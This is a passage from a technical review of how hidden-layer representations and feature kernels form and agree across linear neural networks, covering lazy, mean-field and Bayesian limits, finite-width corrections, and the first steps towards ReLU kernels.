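Below the threshold, more accurate networks do not always agree more with each other. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the relative error there is (1 − α) + α/((1 − α)SNR). At an SNR of 1, networks with α = 0.1 are about as accurate as networks with α = 2, but their correlation with each other is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at α = 2. They are also more accurate than networks with α = 0.5, which agree more with each other. A network trained on very few examples avoids large errors because its outputs are close to zero, but the little it has learned comes from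 directions that the other network mostly lacks. Hastie and colleagues also point out that when the SNR is 1 or less, any such fit with α < 1 does worse than always predicting zero.

Umar and Laio relate their result to Braun and colleagues' finding that function and representation can vary independently, but the mechanism is different. In Umar and Laio's networks, the hidden layer is a scaled copy of the output, so two networks' representations differ exactly as much as their predictions do.

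Regularisation removes the dip. Advani and Saxe give the error and weight size for the best penalty on the squared length of ŵ. Suppose that this penalty leads each network to recover a fraction f of the teacher's map on average. Two independent networks then have an expected inner product of f²‖w*‖². With the best penalty, the squared length of each map averages f‖w*‖² and the relative error is 1 − f. The correlation is therefore f, or one minus the relative error. For an SNR of 1:

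| α | Error, no penalty | Correlation, no penalty | Error, best penalty | Correlation, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With the best penalty, more data always improves both accuracy and agreement. Stopping training early should have a similar effect, because the network learns directions with small eigenvalues most slowly. In Advani and Saxe's single-layer example, the error with the best stopping time was within 3% of the error with the best penalty. Umar and Laio consider only networks that have converged, so their dip applies to training without a penalty or early stopping.

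### A shared eigenbasis

Umar and Laio's derivation assumes that the XXᵀ matrices of the two samples have the same eigenvectors, which is not true of independent random samples. This makes no difference above the threshold, because the two networks' noise is independent whatever the eigenvectors are.

Below the threshold, it matters whether the two networks learn along the same n directions. If they did, the formula would have no factor α, and the correlation at α = 0.5 and an SNR of 1 would be 0.33 instead of 0.17. The value 0.33 is correct for two networks that receive the same inputs with independently noisy targets. Umar and Laio's derivation sums over shared directions, so it does not produce the factor α that appears in their final formula. The formula is still correct for independent inputs, because the factor comes from the limited overlap between the spaces in which the two networks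 learn.

The simulated networks trained on independent inputs, so agreement with the theory supports the formula but does not show that the eigenvectors are shared. At an SNR of 1, agreement would hardly test the factor α. The predicted CCE at α = 0.5 is 0.0002 with the factor and 0.003 without it, but an estimate from 10,000 ranks sorted into about 100 bins, as in Umar and Laio's method, should be about 0.005 too high even for unrelated layers. At an SNR of 5, the predictions are 0.004 and 0.10, which a simulation can easily tell apart.

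### A rank-one hidden layer

The assumption that the hidden layer responds to a single combination of inputs is safer. Advani and Saxe compared equations based on it with full gradient descent at several depths, and the two matched closely when the initial weights were small. The assumption would fail if the initial weights were large. Below the threshold, large initial weights would also leave each network with its own random weights along the directions its data do not cover, however long it trained. With several outputs, the hidden layer has several modes, and sampling noise can change their relative strengths as well as their directions. Advani and Saxe warn that extending their analysis to this case is not straightforward.

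### Unequal input variances

Umar and Laio use inputs that vary equally in all directions, but above the threshold their formula also holds for unequal variances. Hastie and colleagues show that the error in this regime does not depend on the input covariance. Neither does the correlation, provided that SNR means the variance of the noise-free output divided by that of the noise, and that the test inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. A direction with a quarter of the variance has four times the error variance in its weight, but a given weight error in that direction adds a quarter as much variance to the output, so the two effects cancel. Predictions suffer from errors in directions that vary less in the training sample than in the test inputs.

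The single-output version of the running example, with target x1 + 3x2, shows this cancellation. Suppose two networks train on the same four inputs, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 13, equal to the variance of the target. The squares of the first coordinate sum to 16 and those of the second to 4, so the errors in the two learned multipliers have variances of 13/16 and 13/4. After multiplying by the input variances of 4 and 1, each error adds 3.25 to the output variance. The correlation is therefore 13/(13 + 6.5), or about 0.67. This is higher than the 0.5 the formula gives for α = 2, because these four inputs cover both directions in exact proportion to their variances, while a random sample would not.

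Even so, the noise often changes which inputs have similar hidden representations. Without noise, inputs A and B produce activities in the ratio 5:−1. With noise, B's output still averages −1 but has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so about 36% of such networks give A and B activities of the same sign.

Below the threshold, the input covariance does affect agreement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use equations that do not require a shared eigenbasis. Applied to least squares, these equations imply that a network recovers on average a fraction

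λ/(λ + κ)

of the teacher's weight along a direction whose true input variance is λ. The number κ is set so that the fractions add up to n. With equal variances, every fraction is α.

Suppose instead that half the directions have variance 4 and half have variance 1, the teacher's weights are equally strong in both, and n = d/2. Then κ = 2, and each network recovers two thirds of the teacher's weights along the high-variance directions but only one third along the others. Without noise, the unequal variances raise the correlation between two networks from 0.5 to about 0.63. At an SNR of 1, the increase is much smaller, from 0.17 to about 0.20.

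Wang and colleagues developed their theory to explain why image generators trained on non-overlapping sets of photographs produce similar images from the same random noise. These generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in small steps. In the linear version, each step uses a linear map to estimate a clean image from a noisy one. Two such maps trained on different sets differ most along directions whose variance is close to κ, which in this setting is somewhat larger than the variance of the added noise. Both maps preserve directions of much larger variance and suppress those of much smaller variance, so they differ little along either.

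In the finished images, disagreement along high-variance directions starts to shrink with fairly few training images, but disagreement along low-variance directions stays almost constant until the training sets are much larger. Separately trained linear models therefore need far fewer training images to agree on the broad outline of a face than on its fine detail.

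## Feature kernels in infinitely wide linear networks

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ because they start from different random weights. Widening the hidden layers shrinks this difference, and at infinite width the networks have the same feature kernels. Depending on the scale of the output, the kernels match because the networks learned the same features or because both preserved the similarities between inputs.

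### Why wide layers become predictable

Before training, the feature kernel of every layer approaches the input kernel Kx as the width N grows, because each entry is an average over N random units.

In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) show that the kernels stay predictable during training. Each unit's activity remains random, but all units in a layer follow one probability distribution, which is the same for every network of the same design trained on the same data.

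Their network has L hidden layers of N units, and its starting weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1. The first hidden layer computes W1x/√Ni, each later layer divides by √N instead, and the output is

f = w·h/(γ0N),

where h is the activity of the last hidden layer and w contains the readout weights. The learning rate is proportional to γ0²N, so that the initial speed of learning does not depend on γ0.

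With one hidden layer, the activity of unit i for an input x then changes at the rate

dhᵢ(x)/dt = γ0wᵢ Σμ Kx(x, xμ)Δμ,

where Δμ is the target minus the output for training example μ. Each unit moves at a speed proportional to γ0. The output multiplies this movement by wᵢ/(γ0N), so γ0 cancels, and the N units together move the output at a rate that depends on neither γ0 nor N. A smaller γ0 therefore lets the network make the same change in its output with smaller changes in its features.

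A common scaling divides the output by √N rather than N, which amounts to setting γ0 = 1/√N. Features then move less in wider networks, and not at all in the infinite-width limit, called the lazy limit. Holding γ0 fixed as N grows keeps features moving at any width and gives the mean-field limit.

### Perfect agreement without learning

In the lazy limit, the feature kernel of every layer equals Kx throughout training. Any hidden layer of one network therefore has a CKA of 1 with any hidden layer of another, even if the two networks learned different tasks. Each layer also has a CKA of 1 with the raw inputs.

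The neural tangent kernel also stays constant, at (L + 1)Kx, so a lazy network of any depth trains like a single weight matrix, but L + 1 times as fast. In the running example, the hidden variance ratio stays at 4:1.

The outputs of two lazy networks can still differ. When the output is divided by √N, an untrained network computes a random function that does not shrink as the width grows. Training corrects this function only along directions in which the inputs vary.

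Infinitely wide mean-field networks also match each other exactly, because their kernels are just as predictable, but those kernels depend on the targets. Two very wide networks can therefore have a similarity of 1 with a great deal of feature learning or with none. Comparing each network's kernel with the input kernel distinguishes the two cases.

### Equations for a moving kernel

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how the kernels change using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes one typical unit and summarises all the others by averages. Each layer has two such averages. The forward kernel Hˡ is the average product of a unit's activities for two inputs at two times. The backward kernel Gˡ is the corresponding average for the unit's backward signal, which measures how strongly the unit affects the output. In a linear network this signal depends only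 on the weights above the unit, so Gˡ depends only on the two times, not on the inputs.

The theory needs pairs of times because the initial weights contribute to the activity throughout training, so a unit's fluctuations at different times are correlated.

List a unit's activities for all inputs and times in one long vector h, and its backward signals in another vector g. They obey

h = u + γ0Cg

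g = r + γ0Dh.

Here u and r are the random signals that arrive through the initial weights from the layers below and above. They are independent Gaussian vectors with covariances Hˡ⁻¹ and Gˡ⁺¹. The matrices C and D describe the effect of the weight changes and include a correction because the same initial weights carry signals in both directions. Both depend only on kernels and errors.

In a nonlinear network, one has to simulate many random units to find the averages. In a linear network the two equations have a direct solution,

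h = (I − γ0²CD)⁻¹(u + γ0Cr),

and since this is a linear function of Gaussian vectors with known covariances, its own covariance follows at once:

Hˡ = (I − γ0²CD)⁻¹ [Hˡ⁻¹ + γ0²CGˡ⁺¹Cᵀ] [(I − γ0²CD)⁻¹]ᵀ.

A similar formula gives Gˡ. Because C and D depend on the kernels, one starts from a guess, computes new kernels, and repeats. This usually converges in five to ten rounds.

The derivation doesn't restrict Kx, the lowest kernel in the chain, so the equations hold for any input covariance and any targets, unlike the exact solutions for whitened inputs. However, they generally have to be solved numerically. For n examples and T time steps the matrices have nT rows, so solving the equations takes less compute than training a network only if the width is much larger than nT. Bordelon and Pehlevan also acknowledge that the derivation is not entirely rigorous and assumes that n and T stay fixed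 as the width grows.

### The rank-one spike

With one hidden layer, the theory reduces to three differential equations. Let f be the vector of outputs on the n training inputs, y the vector of targets, and Δ = y − f. Then

dH/dt = γ0²(KxΔfᵀ + fΔᵀKx)

dG/dt = 2γ0² f·Δ

df/dt = (H + GKx)Δ,

starting from H = Kx, G = 1 and f = 0.

The solution is simple when Kx = I. This is a slightly different kind of whitening from the one used so far, because it makes the training inputs perpendicular to one another and so requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. The output then always points along y. Write |y| for the length of y and Hy for the strength of the kernel along it. Hy and G both start at 1 and grow at the same rate, so they remain equal, and

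dHy/dt = 2γ0²|f||Δ|, d|f|/dt = 2Hy|Δ|.

It follows that Hy² − γ0²|f|² is constant. Its initial value is 1, so at the end of training, when f = y, Hy equals √(1 + γ0²|y|²). In all other directions the kernel stays at 1. The final kernel is therefore

I + [√(1 + γ0²|y|²) − 1] yyᵀ/|y|².

Training has added one direction, a rank-one spike along the targets:

| γ0\|y\| | Size of spike | Time to reach 90% of the target | Cosine between initial and final kernels (ten inputs) |
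|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| √3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 9.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the kernel has doubled along the target, but the cosine has hardly changed. High similarity to the initial kernel is therefore weak evidence that a network is lazy, especially when there are many inputs, because a single new direction is then only a small part of the kernel.

Increasing γ0 speeds up learning and changes the learning curve from an exponential to a sigmoid. The output follows d|f|/dt = 2√(1 + γ0²|f|²)(|y| − |f|), which has the same form as Dominé and colleagues' equation for unequal layers, with 2/γ0 in place of the imbalance. In the earlier sections, small initial weights slowed rich learning, but here the learning rate grows with γ0², which more than compensates.

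### The spike with unequal input variances

The same approach gives the kernel for any inputs and any fixed number of outputs. Let M = W1ᵀW1/N, so that the feature kernel is XᵀMX/Ni, and let W be the linear map that the network computes. With this random start, gradient flow keeps M² − γ0²Ni WᵀW at its initial value, the identity matrix. Therefore

M = √(I + γ0²Ni WᵀW)

at every moment of training. For balanced weights, the square root contained only WᵀW. The extra identity matrix comes from the random initial weights and preserves the similarities of the inputs.

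In the running example, Ni = 2 and the target map is diag(1, 3), so the final hidden variances are in the ratio 4√(1 + 2γ0²) : √(1 + 18γ0²). This ratio is 4:1 in the lazy limit, about 4:1.9 for γ0 = 0.5 and 4:2.5 for γ0 = 1, and it approaches 4:3 as γ0 grows. Since 4:3 is the minimum weight-norm ratio, rich training at infinite width leads to the same representation as small initial weights.

### Depth, finite width and weight decay

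Deeper networks change their features more at the same γ0. Bordelon and Pehlevan found this by solving the full equations. An expansion for small γ0 gives a relative change in the tangent kernel of order Lγ0², which also grows with the depth L. Under the common scaling, where γ0 = 1/√N, this becomes L/N, so a finite network is close to lazy only if it is much wider than it is deep.

The infinite-width equations also describe networks of ordinary size. In a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 20 examples, the predicted kernels closely matched the measured ones in every layer. In a similar network with 100 examples and γ0 = 1, the full theory accurately predicted the training error, but the small-γ0 expansion did not, and neither did a simpler theory that treats the forward and backward weights as independent.

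Weight decay at rate λ gradually erases the initial weights, whose contribution to each unit's activity fades as e^(−λt). In the lazy limit nothing replaces this contribution, so both the kernel and the output shrink to zero. With γ0 above zero, a learned representation can survive. For one hidden layer and Kx = I, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the output settles at length |y| − λ/γ0 if γ0|y| is larger than λ, and at zero otherwise. The surviving kernel is (γ0|y| − λ)yyᵀ/|y|², which contains only the learned direction and none of the similarities inherited from the inputs.

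### One gradient step at any depth

For deeper networks, one can still write down the kernel explicitly after a single step of gradient descent. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, do this for the same kind of network with γ0 = 1 and mean squared error. After one step of size η on n examples, the feature kernel of layer l at infinite width is

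Kx + (η²d_l/n²) Kx y yᵀ Kx, with d_l = l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/6.

The coefficient d_l is the sum of the squares from 1² to l², which gives 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers. The step adds a multiple of the backward signal to the first layer's activity. This contribution appears twice in the second layer, once because the layer's own weights have changed and once because its input has. Passing the changed input through random weights also adds an unrelated signal of size 1, so the squared size is 2² + 1² = 5. In the third layer it is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14. There is no term proportional to η because a layer's initial activity is uncorrelated with its backward signal.

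Bhandarkar and Hanin checked the formula on networks with ten hidden layers, 30 inputs and 10 examples. As the width rose towards 5,000, both the shape of the change and its growth from layer to layer approached the prediction.

The new direction is Kxy rather than y, so it emphasises the part of the targets that follows high-variance input directions. In input space, the step strengthens the response along c, the vector of input-target covariances. Networks with small initial weights also align with c first.

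For the running example with the single target x1 + 3x2, c is (4, 3). The first step with η = 1 raises the cosine between the hidden activities of inputs A and B from 0.60 to 0.90 in the first layer and to 0.98 in the second. But if a network with one hidden layer and γ0 = 1 trains to the end by gradient flow, the cosine falls to 0.14. So the first step can change a similarity in the opposite direction from training as a whole.

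### Ridge regression on the learned kernel

To test whether the new features are useful, Bhandarkar and Hanin use each kernel for ridge regression. This is kernel regression with λI added to the kernel table, so the prediction for an input x is

K(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values for x. A larger ridge strength λ shrinks the predictions more. They found that the learned kernel gives the same predictor as Kx, multiplied by a constant.

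A short calculation shows why. Let s = η²d_l/n², let K′ = Kx + sKxyyᵀKx be the new kernel, and let z = (K′ + λI)⁻¹y. With q = yᵀKxz, which is a single number, the new prediction is Kx(x, X)(z + sqy). Multiplying the last bracket by Kx + λI gives

(K′ + λI)z + λsqy = (1 + λsq)y.

The bracket therefore equals (1 + λsq)(Kx + λI)⁻¹y, which is the old solution times 1 + λsq. This result depends on the spike being in the direction Kxy. A spike in an unrelated direction would change the predictor's shape as well as its size.

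The factor is at least 1. Without a ridge it equals 1, so the learned features make no difference to the fit. They also make no difference when only the sign of the prediction matters, as in binary classification.

For numerical predictions, the factor can help by offsetting the ridge's shrinkage. A ridge shrinks the predictor most along low-variance directions, where noise causes the most error, but also somewhat along the others. Enlarging the whole predictor restores its size along high-variance directions and leaves it smaller along low-variance ones than it would be without a ridge. This reduces the systematic error but amplifies noise, so it helps only if enough of the target lies along high-variance directions.

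Bhandarkar and Hanin make this condition precise for a spiked covariance. As before, let ρ be the size of the spike and α its alignment with a target of unit length. The targets have noise of variance σ², and ψ = n/Ni < 1 is the number of examples per input dimension. In the limit of many examples and dimensions, the learned kernel with the best ridge beats Kx with the best ridge whenever

(1 + ρψ)²/[ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)²] < α²/σ² < (1 + ρψ)³/[ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − ψ)³].

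For ψ = 0.2 and ρ = 10, the lower limit is 9/(110 × 0.64), or about 0.13, and the upper limit is 27/(110 × 0.512), or about 0.48. If the noise variance is 1, the condition requires an alignment between about 0.36 and 0.69. Below the lower limit, a slight enlargement adds more error by amplifying noise than it corrects. Below the upper limit, some ridge is guaranteed to be useful. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may also be an advantage outside these limits. As the spike grows, the lower limit falls towards ψ²/(1 − ψ)², here 0.06, and the upper limit grows without bound.

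The gain inside the window can be moderate. For α²/σ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the error formulas give a minimum error of about 1.08 with Kx and 0.93 with a strongly updated kernel, compared with 3.5 for always predicting zero. The update also has to be large, with η²d_l comparable to the number of input dimensions, Ni. The example assumes η²d_l/Ni = 10, which for 5,000 input dimensions means a step size of about 224 for the first layer or 11 for the tenth.

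If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the spike is perpendicular to the target, no step size or depth improves on Kx with a ridge of λ = σ². In the equal-variance case, this is because all target directions are equivalent, so the error is the same as for a target chosen at random. Ridge regression with λ = σ² is already the best possible estimate for such a target. Whitened inputs would therefore hide the benefit of feature learning in this setting.

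### Width, depth and data growing together

All these limits hold the number of examples fixed while the width goes to infinity, or at least take the width to infinity first, but in practice the two can be of similar size. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) lets the width, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. Its main simplification is to sum over the examples before summing over the units, which is possible only in linear networks. Each layer then needs one activity vector, averaged over the training set with the errors as weights, instead of a vector for every example, so the compute needed to solve the equations no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

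For inputs of equal variance and a noisy linear target, the expected test error is the sum of three parts. The first is the error of the average network, which depends on width and data. The second comes from the random initial weights and contains the factor Ni/(γ0²N). The third comes from the random choice of examples and contains the factor Ni/n. Networks trained on the same data therefore agree exactly only when their width is much larger than the input dimension. When the two are comparable, the initial weights still affect what each network computes.

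With γ0 fixed, wider networks learned faster, and the best learning rate stayed about the same at every width. This matches engineers' practice of tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it for a large one. Under the common output scaling, wider networks could train more slowly because their features moved less, and the best learning rate increased with width.

Depth behaves similarly in residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input. If the added part is proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, training approaches a definite limit as the network gets deeper. If its scale stays constant, the activations diverge with depth and the best learning rate shifts by several orders of magnitude.

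An approximate version of the theory covers unequal input variances, including the power laws common in natural data. Suppose the input variances fall off as a power of their rank, and let b describe how quickly the target's share of the output variance falls off as the input variances decrease. When b is small, the task is hard because much of the target lies in low-variance directions. The test error of a lazy network decreases with training time t as t^(−b). The test error of a very wide network that learns features decreases as t^(−2b/(1 + b)) if b is less than 1, and at the lazy rate otherwise.

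For b = 0.5, the exponent improves from 1/2 to 2/3, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as long instead of 10,000 times. Earlier work found the same exponents for one hidden layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory extends them to deeper linear networks, so adding layers does not improve the rate further.

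## Representations averaged over a Bayesian posterior

Gradient flow and SGD each follow one network from its starting weights. A Bayesian analysis instead averages the hidden kernel over all weight settings consistent with the data, weighting each by its posterior probability. In a very wide linear network, this average can stay close to the input kernel even if every network included fits the targets perfectly.

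### Prior, posterior and noisy training

The prior is the probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and each layer divides its input by the square root of the input's dimension. The analysis assumes the targets equal the network's outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance T, called the temperature. Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(−E/T), where E is half the total squared error. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on weights that fit the data exactly.

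A form of noisy training called Langevin dynamics samples from this posterior:

dθ = −(∇E + Tθ)dt + √(2T) dB,

where θ contains all the weights and dB is independent random noise. The term Tθ is weight decay. In directions that the data do not constrain, the decay shrinks the weights and the noise enlarges them again, which keeps their variance at 1. The noise has the same strength for every weight, unlike SGD noise, which depends on the activity and the backward signals. The two kinds of noise can therefore favour different representations.

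### Why the input kernel survives

The feature kernel of every layer, averaged over the prior, equals Kx at any width. Conditioning on the data can change this average only by reweighting the kernels that random weights produce, and in a very wide network these kernels are all nearly the same. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) concludes that at infinite width the posterior over hidden representations equals the prior, so the network learns no features.

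A network with one hidden layer shows what the data have to overcome. Let Ky = YᵀY/No be the output kernel, and suppose that it shares its eigenvectors with Kx. Let kx and ky be their eigenvalues along one of these directions, and k the strength of the hidden kernel there. When T is zero, the method in Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, amounts to maximising

N(ln k − k/kx) − No(ln k + ky/k).

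The first term comes from the prior on the first layer and is largest at k = kx. The second comes from fitting the targets and is largest at k = ky. The first term is weighted by the number of hidden units and the second by the number of outputs, so with a fixed dataset the first dominates as the width grows.

### The leading correction at finite width

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, calculated how far the average kernel moves when the network is wide but not infinite. For a deep linear network with hidden layers of width N, the average kernel of layer l is

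Kx + (lNo/N) KxΓ⁻¹(Ky − Γ)Γ⁻¹Kx, where Γ = Kx + TI,

plus terms of order 1/N². If the widths differ, a sum of No divided by the width of each layer up to l replaces lNo/N. A narrow layer in an otherwise wide network therefore changes the kernels from that layer onwards, but hardly affects those before it.

The targets enter only through Ky, so rotating the outputs has no effect. Everything else in the formula comes from the inputs, the noise and the size of the network. Along a direction where Kx has eigenvalue kx, noise multiplies the contribution of Ky by [kx/(kx + T)]², which suppresses what the network learns along directions of low input variance. Without noise, the formula reduces to

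Kx + (lNo/N)(Ky − Kx),

provided that a linear map can fit the targets exactly.

The factor l appears because the posterior only reweights fluctuations that the prior already contains. Each random layer adds fluctuations to the kernel with a variance of order 1/N, so later layers have more variation to reweight.

In the running example, the hidden variance ratio in layer l is 4:(1 + 16l/N). With 100 units per layer, it is 4:1.16 in the first hidden layer and 4:1.32 in the second, if there is one. Target noise of variance 2 would change the first-layer ratio to about 4:1.04.

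Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the formula by Langevin sampling on 5,000 handwritten digits, using linear networks with two hidden layers. As predicted, the deviation from the input kernel fell in proportion to 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. They typically discarded about two million steps of each run and averaged over another two million. They observed that the initial weights did not affect the final average.

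Single networks are much less consistent than this average. At a width of 100, randomness in the weights changes the ratio in the running example by about 20%, while learning shifts its average by 16%. At a width of 1,000, the figures are about 6% and 1.6%. A comparison of two sampled networks could therefore easily fail to show what both have learned.

### From the input kernel to the output kernel

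Aitchison's approach also covers networks in which the number of outputs is comparable to the width. Setting the derivative of the expression above to zero gives

k² − (1 − No/N)kx k − (No/N)kx ky = 0.

This describes the average kernel when N and No are both large. To apply it to the running example, repeat each of the two targets many times, which leaves Ky unchanged:

| Hidden units per output | Hidden variance ratio |
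|---|---|
| Infinitely many | 4:1 |
| 50 | 4:1.14 |
| 10 | 4:1.5 |
| 1 | 4:3 |
| 0.1 | 4:6 |
| Almost none | 4:9 |

The leading correction gives 4:1.8 for ten units per output, so it already overestimates the change there. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) uses the same idea to keep representation learning in an infinite network. It increases the number of outputs along with the width, so the data's influence grows as fast as the prior's.

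Aitchison compared this average with the most probable setting of the weights, which weight decay without noise finds. That setting is the minimum weight-norm solution, so its kernels change smoothly from the input kernel to the output kernel across the layers, as in a balanced network. Width affects only their scale, so with one hidden layer the ratio is 4:3 at any width.

The most probable weights can differ greatly from typical ones because there are so many weights. A random vector of 10,000 independent Gaussians of variance 1 almost always has a length near 100, although its most probable value is the zero vector. Typical posterior weights likewise contain a large random part that the most probable weights lack, and this part carries the input kernel into the hidden layer.

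Aitchison also trained a 34-layer image classifier with SGD, and the infinite-width posterior described its representations poorly. The correlation between the trained network's kernel and that of the corresponding infinite network was only about 0.5 in the first layer and almost zero in the last. In the later layers, the trained network's kernel increasingly resembled the output kernel.

### When width and data grow together

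Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, let the width N, the input dimension and the number of examples P grow together with a fixed ratio α = P/N, rather than taking the width to infinity with a fixed dataset. They integrate over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the readout. For a single output, integrating over a layer only multiplies the kernel of the remaining layers by a number, which they call kernel renormalisation.

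With L hidden layers and no noise, the number u left after integrating over all the layers satisfies

1 − u = α(1 − r/u^L), where r = yᵀKx⁻¹y/P

and y is the column of training targets. Here r measures how large the targets are compared with what the prior expects, which corresponds to r = 1. The variance of the prediction for a new input is u^L times what it would be without hidden layers, but the average prediction does not change. If there is noise, the average prediction is the same as in ridge regression on Kx with a ridge of T/u^L.

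The average hidden kernel does not simply scale by u. With one hidden layer it is

(1 − 1/N)Kx + yyᵀ/(Nu).

Each entry of the kernel differs from the corresponding entry of Kx by only about 1/N, so Li and Sompolinsky describe the kernel as unchanged to leading order. But these small changes add up along the targets. If Kx = I, α = 0.5 and r = 3, then u = 1.5 and the kernel's strength along the targets doubles from 1 to 2, however large the network is. CKA with the input kernel still approaches 1 as P grows, as it does with the spike in mean-field networks.

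The kernels of individual networks again vary around the average, with almost the same random fluctuations as before training, so the earlier estimate for untrained networks still applies. Two networks sampled independently from this posterior would have a CKA of about 1/(1 + α), or 0.67, even though they share their inputs and targets.

With several outputs, a matrix replaces u, and the learned part of the kernel need not resemble the output kernel. In one example, a network's two outputs each classified inputs by their sign along a different direction, one of which had a tenth of the usual input variance. The output kernel showed both classifications clearly, but the learned part of the hidden kernel showed only the one along the high-variance direction. Li and Sompolinsky chose a small prior variance for this example to make the learned part easier to see.

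Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, classify feature learning in deep linear networks as weak, because these networks can express only linear functions. They also describe work showing that nonlinear, fully connected networks reduce to optimally regularised kernel methods when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the width. In their own theory of nonlinear networks, stronger feature learning requires the number of examples to grow as the square of the width.

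### Exact results at finite width

Li and Sompolinsky's method relies on large networks. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, proved an exact formula for networks of finite size, provided that every hidden layer has more units than there are outputs. Under the prior, the outputs on the training set have the same distribution as

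U_Lᵀ···U1ᵀZX/√Ni,

where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Each hidden layer contributes one random matrix U with only No rows and columns, and UᵀU is a Wishart matrix divided by the layer's width. The width therefore enters only as a parameter, and a layer of 1,000 units in a network with two outputs reduces to a two-by-two matrix.

Once the U matrices are fixed, the outputs are Gaussian, so the prior is a mixture of Gaussians. With squared error, the distribution of predictions after training is too, and the data change how much weight each matrix receives. For a single output, Bassetti and colleagues recover Li and Sompolinsky's equation from the most probable values of UᵀU. The numbers that physicists had introduced to simplify an integral correspond to random quantities in an exact formula. The formula describes outputs but does not directly give the average hidden kernels.

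They also proved that, as the width goes to infinity with a fixed dataset, every UᵀU approaches the identity matrix under the usual scaling, whatever the targets are. Dividing the output by a further √N and sharpening the likelihood to match makes UᵀU instead approach a matrix that depends on the inputs and targets. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) uses a similar scaling, with the parameter γ0 from the mean-field limit, and explains that this scaling stops the prior from overwhelming the data.

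### Agreement and disagreement with gradient flow

The result for the rescaled network allows a direct comparison with gradient flow at infinite width. Consider one hidden layer, no noise, and a task that shares its axes with the inputs. Let q be the factor by which learning multiplies the hidden variance of a direction, and s the target multiplier. The most probable q minimises

q − 1 − ln q + γ0²Ni s²/q.

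The first three terms come from the prior and the last from the data. (Bassetti and colleagues print the data term with a minus sign, but the posterior from which they derive it requires a plus.) The solution is

q = ½[1 + √(1 + 4γ0²Ni s²)],

while gradient flow from random weights of variance 1 gives √(1 + γ0²Ni s²). In the running example, the hidden variance ratios are:

| γ0 | Posterior | Gradient flow |
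|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| 0.1 | 4:1.13 | 4:1.08 |
| 0.5 | 4:1.96 | 4:1.91 |
| 1 | 4:2.39 | 4:2.52 |
| Very large | 4:3 | 4:3 |

The Bayesian posterior and gradient flow agree at both extremes and differ little in between. When γ0 is small, the posterior changes the kernel about twice as much as gradient flow does.

Under the usual scaling, the size of the weights matters more. Gradient flow from small weights ends at a ratio near 4:3 at any width, while the posterior with a prior variance of 1 stays near 4:1 if there are many hidden units per output. Reducing the prior variance brings the posterior's ratio closer to that of gradient flow. With 50 hidden units per output, Aitchison's equation, extended to other prior variances, gives 4:1.14 for a prior variance of 1, 4:2.40 for 0.1 and 4:2.93 for 0.01.

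The average function is less sensitive to these choices. If there is no noise and the network can fit the data exactly, the posterior's average prediction matches that of the smallest linear map that fits the data. Gradient flow from small weights converges to the same map. But individual networks in the posterior still respond differently to input directions that the training data do not cover.

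## What carries over to nonlinear networks

Most of the linear results depend on multiplying the weight matrices into a single matrix, which is no longer possible with a nonlinear function between the layers. Some of these results have proven nonlinear counterparts, others have held up only in simulations, and a few fail. The clearest failure is that one can no longer freely rotate a hidden layer without changing what the network computes.

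Most of the evidence concerns two nonlinear functions, ReLU and tanh. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh is close to linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones.

### The fixed kernel of a wide ReLU layer

In the lazy limit, the feature kernel of a nonlinear network stays fixed during training, as in a linear one, but it no longer equals the input kernel. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* writes it as an average over Gaussian numbers. Let u and v be the weighted sums that a random hidden unit computes for two inputs, and let φ be the nonlinear function. The kernel is then the average of φ(u)φ(v). For ReLU and two inputs of unit length with cosine c, this average is

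κ(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π,

scaled so that identical inputs give 1. Cosines of 0 and 0.5 become about 0.32 and 0.61, and a cosine of −1 becomes 0. Unrelated inputs gain some similarity because ReLU activities are never negative.

This kernel is the sum of c/2, which is exactly linear, and a part that is the same for c and −c. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, so the product of two activities contains uv, |u||v| and two cross terms. Each cross term changes sign when u and v both do, so it averages to zero. The uv term gives the linear part of the kernel, and |u||v| gives the rest.

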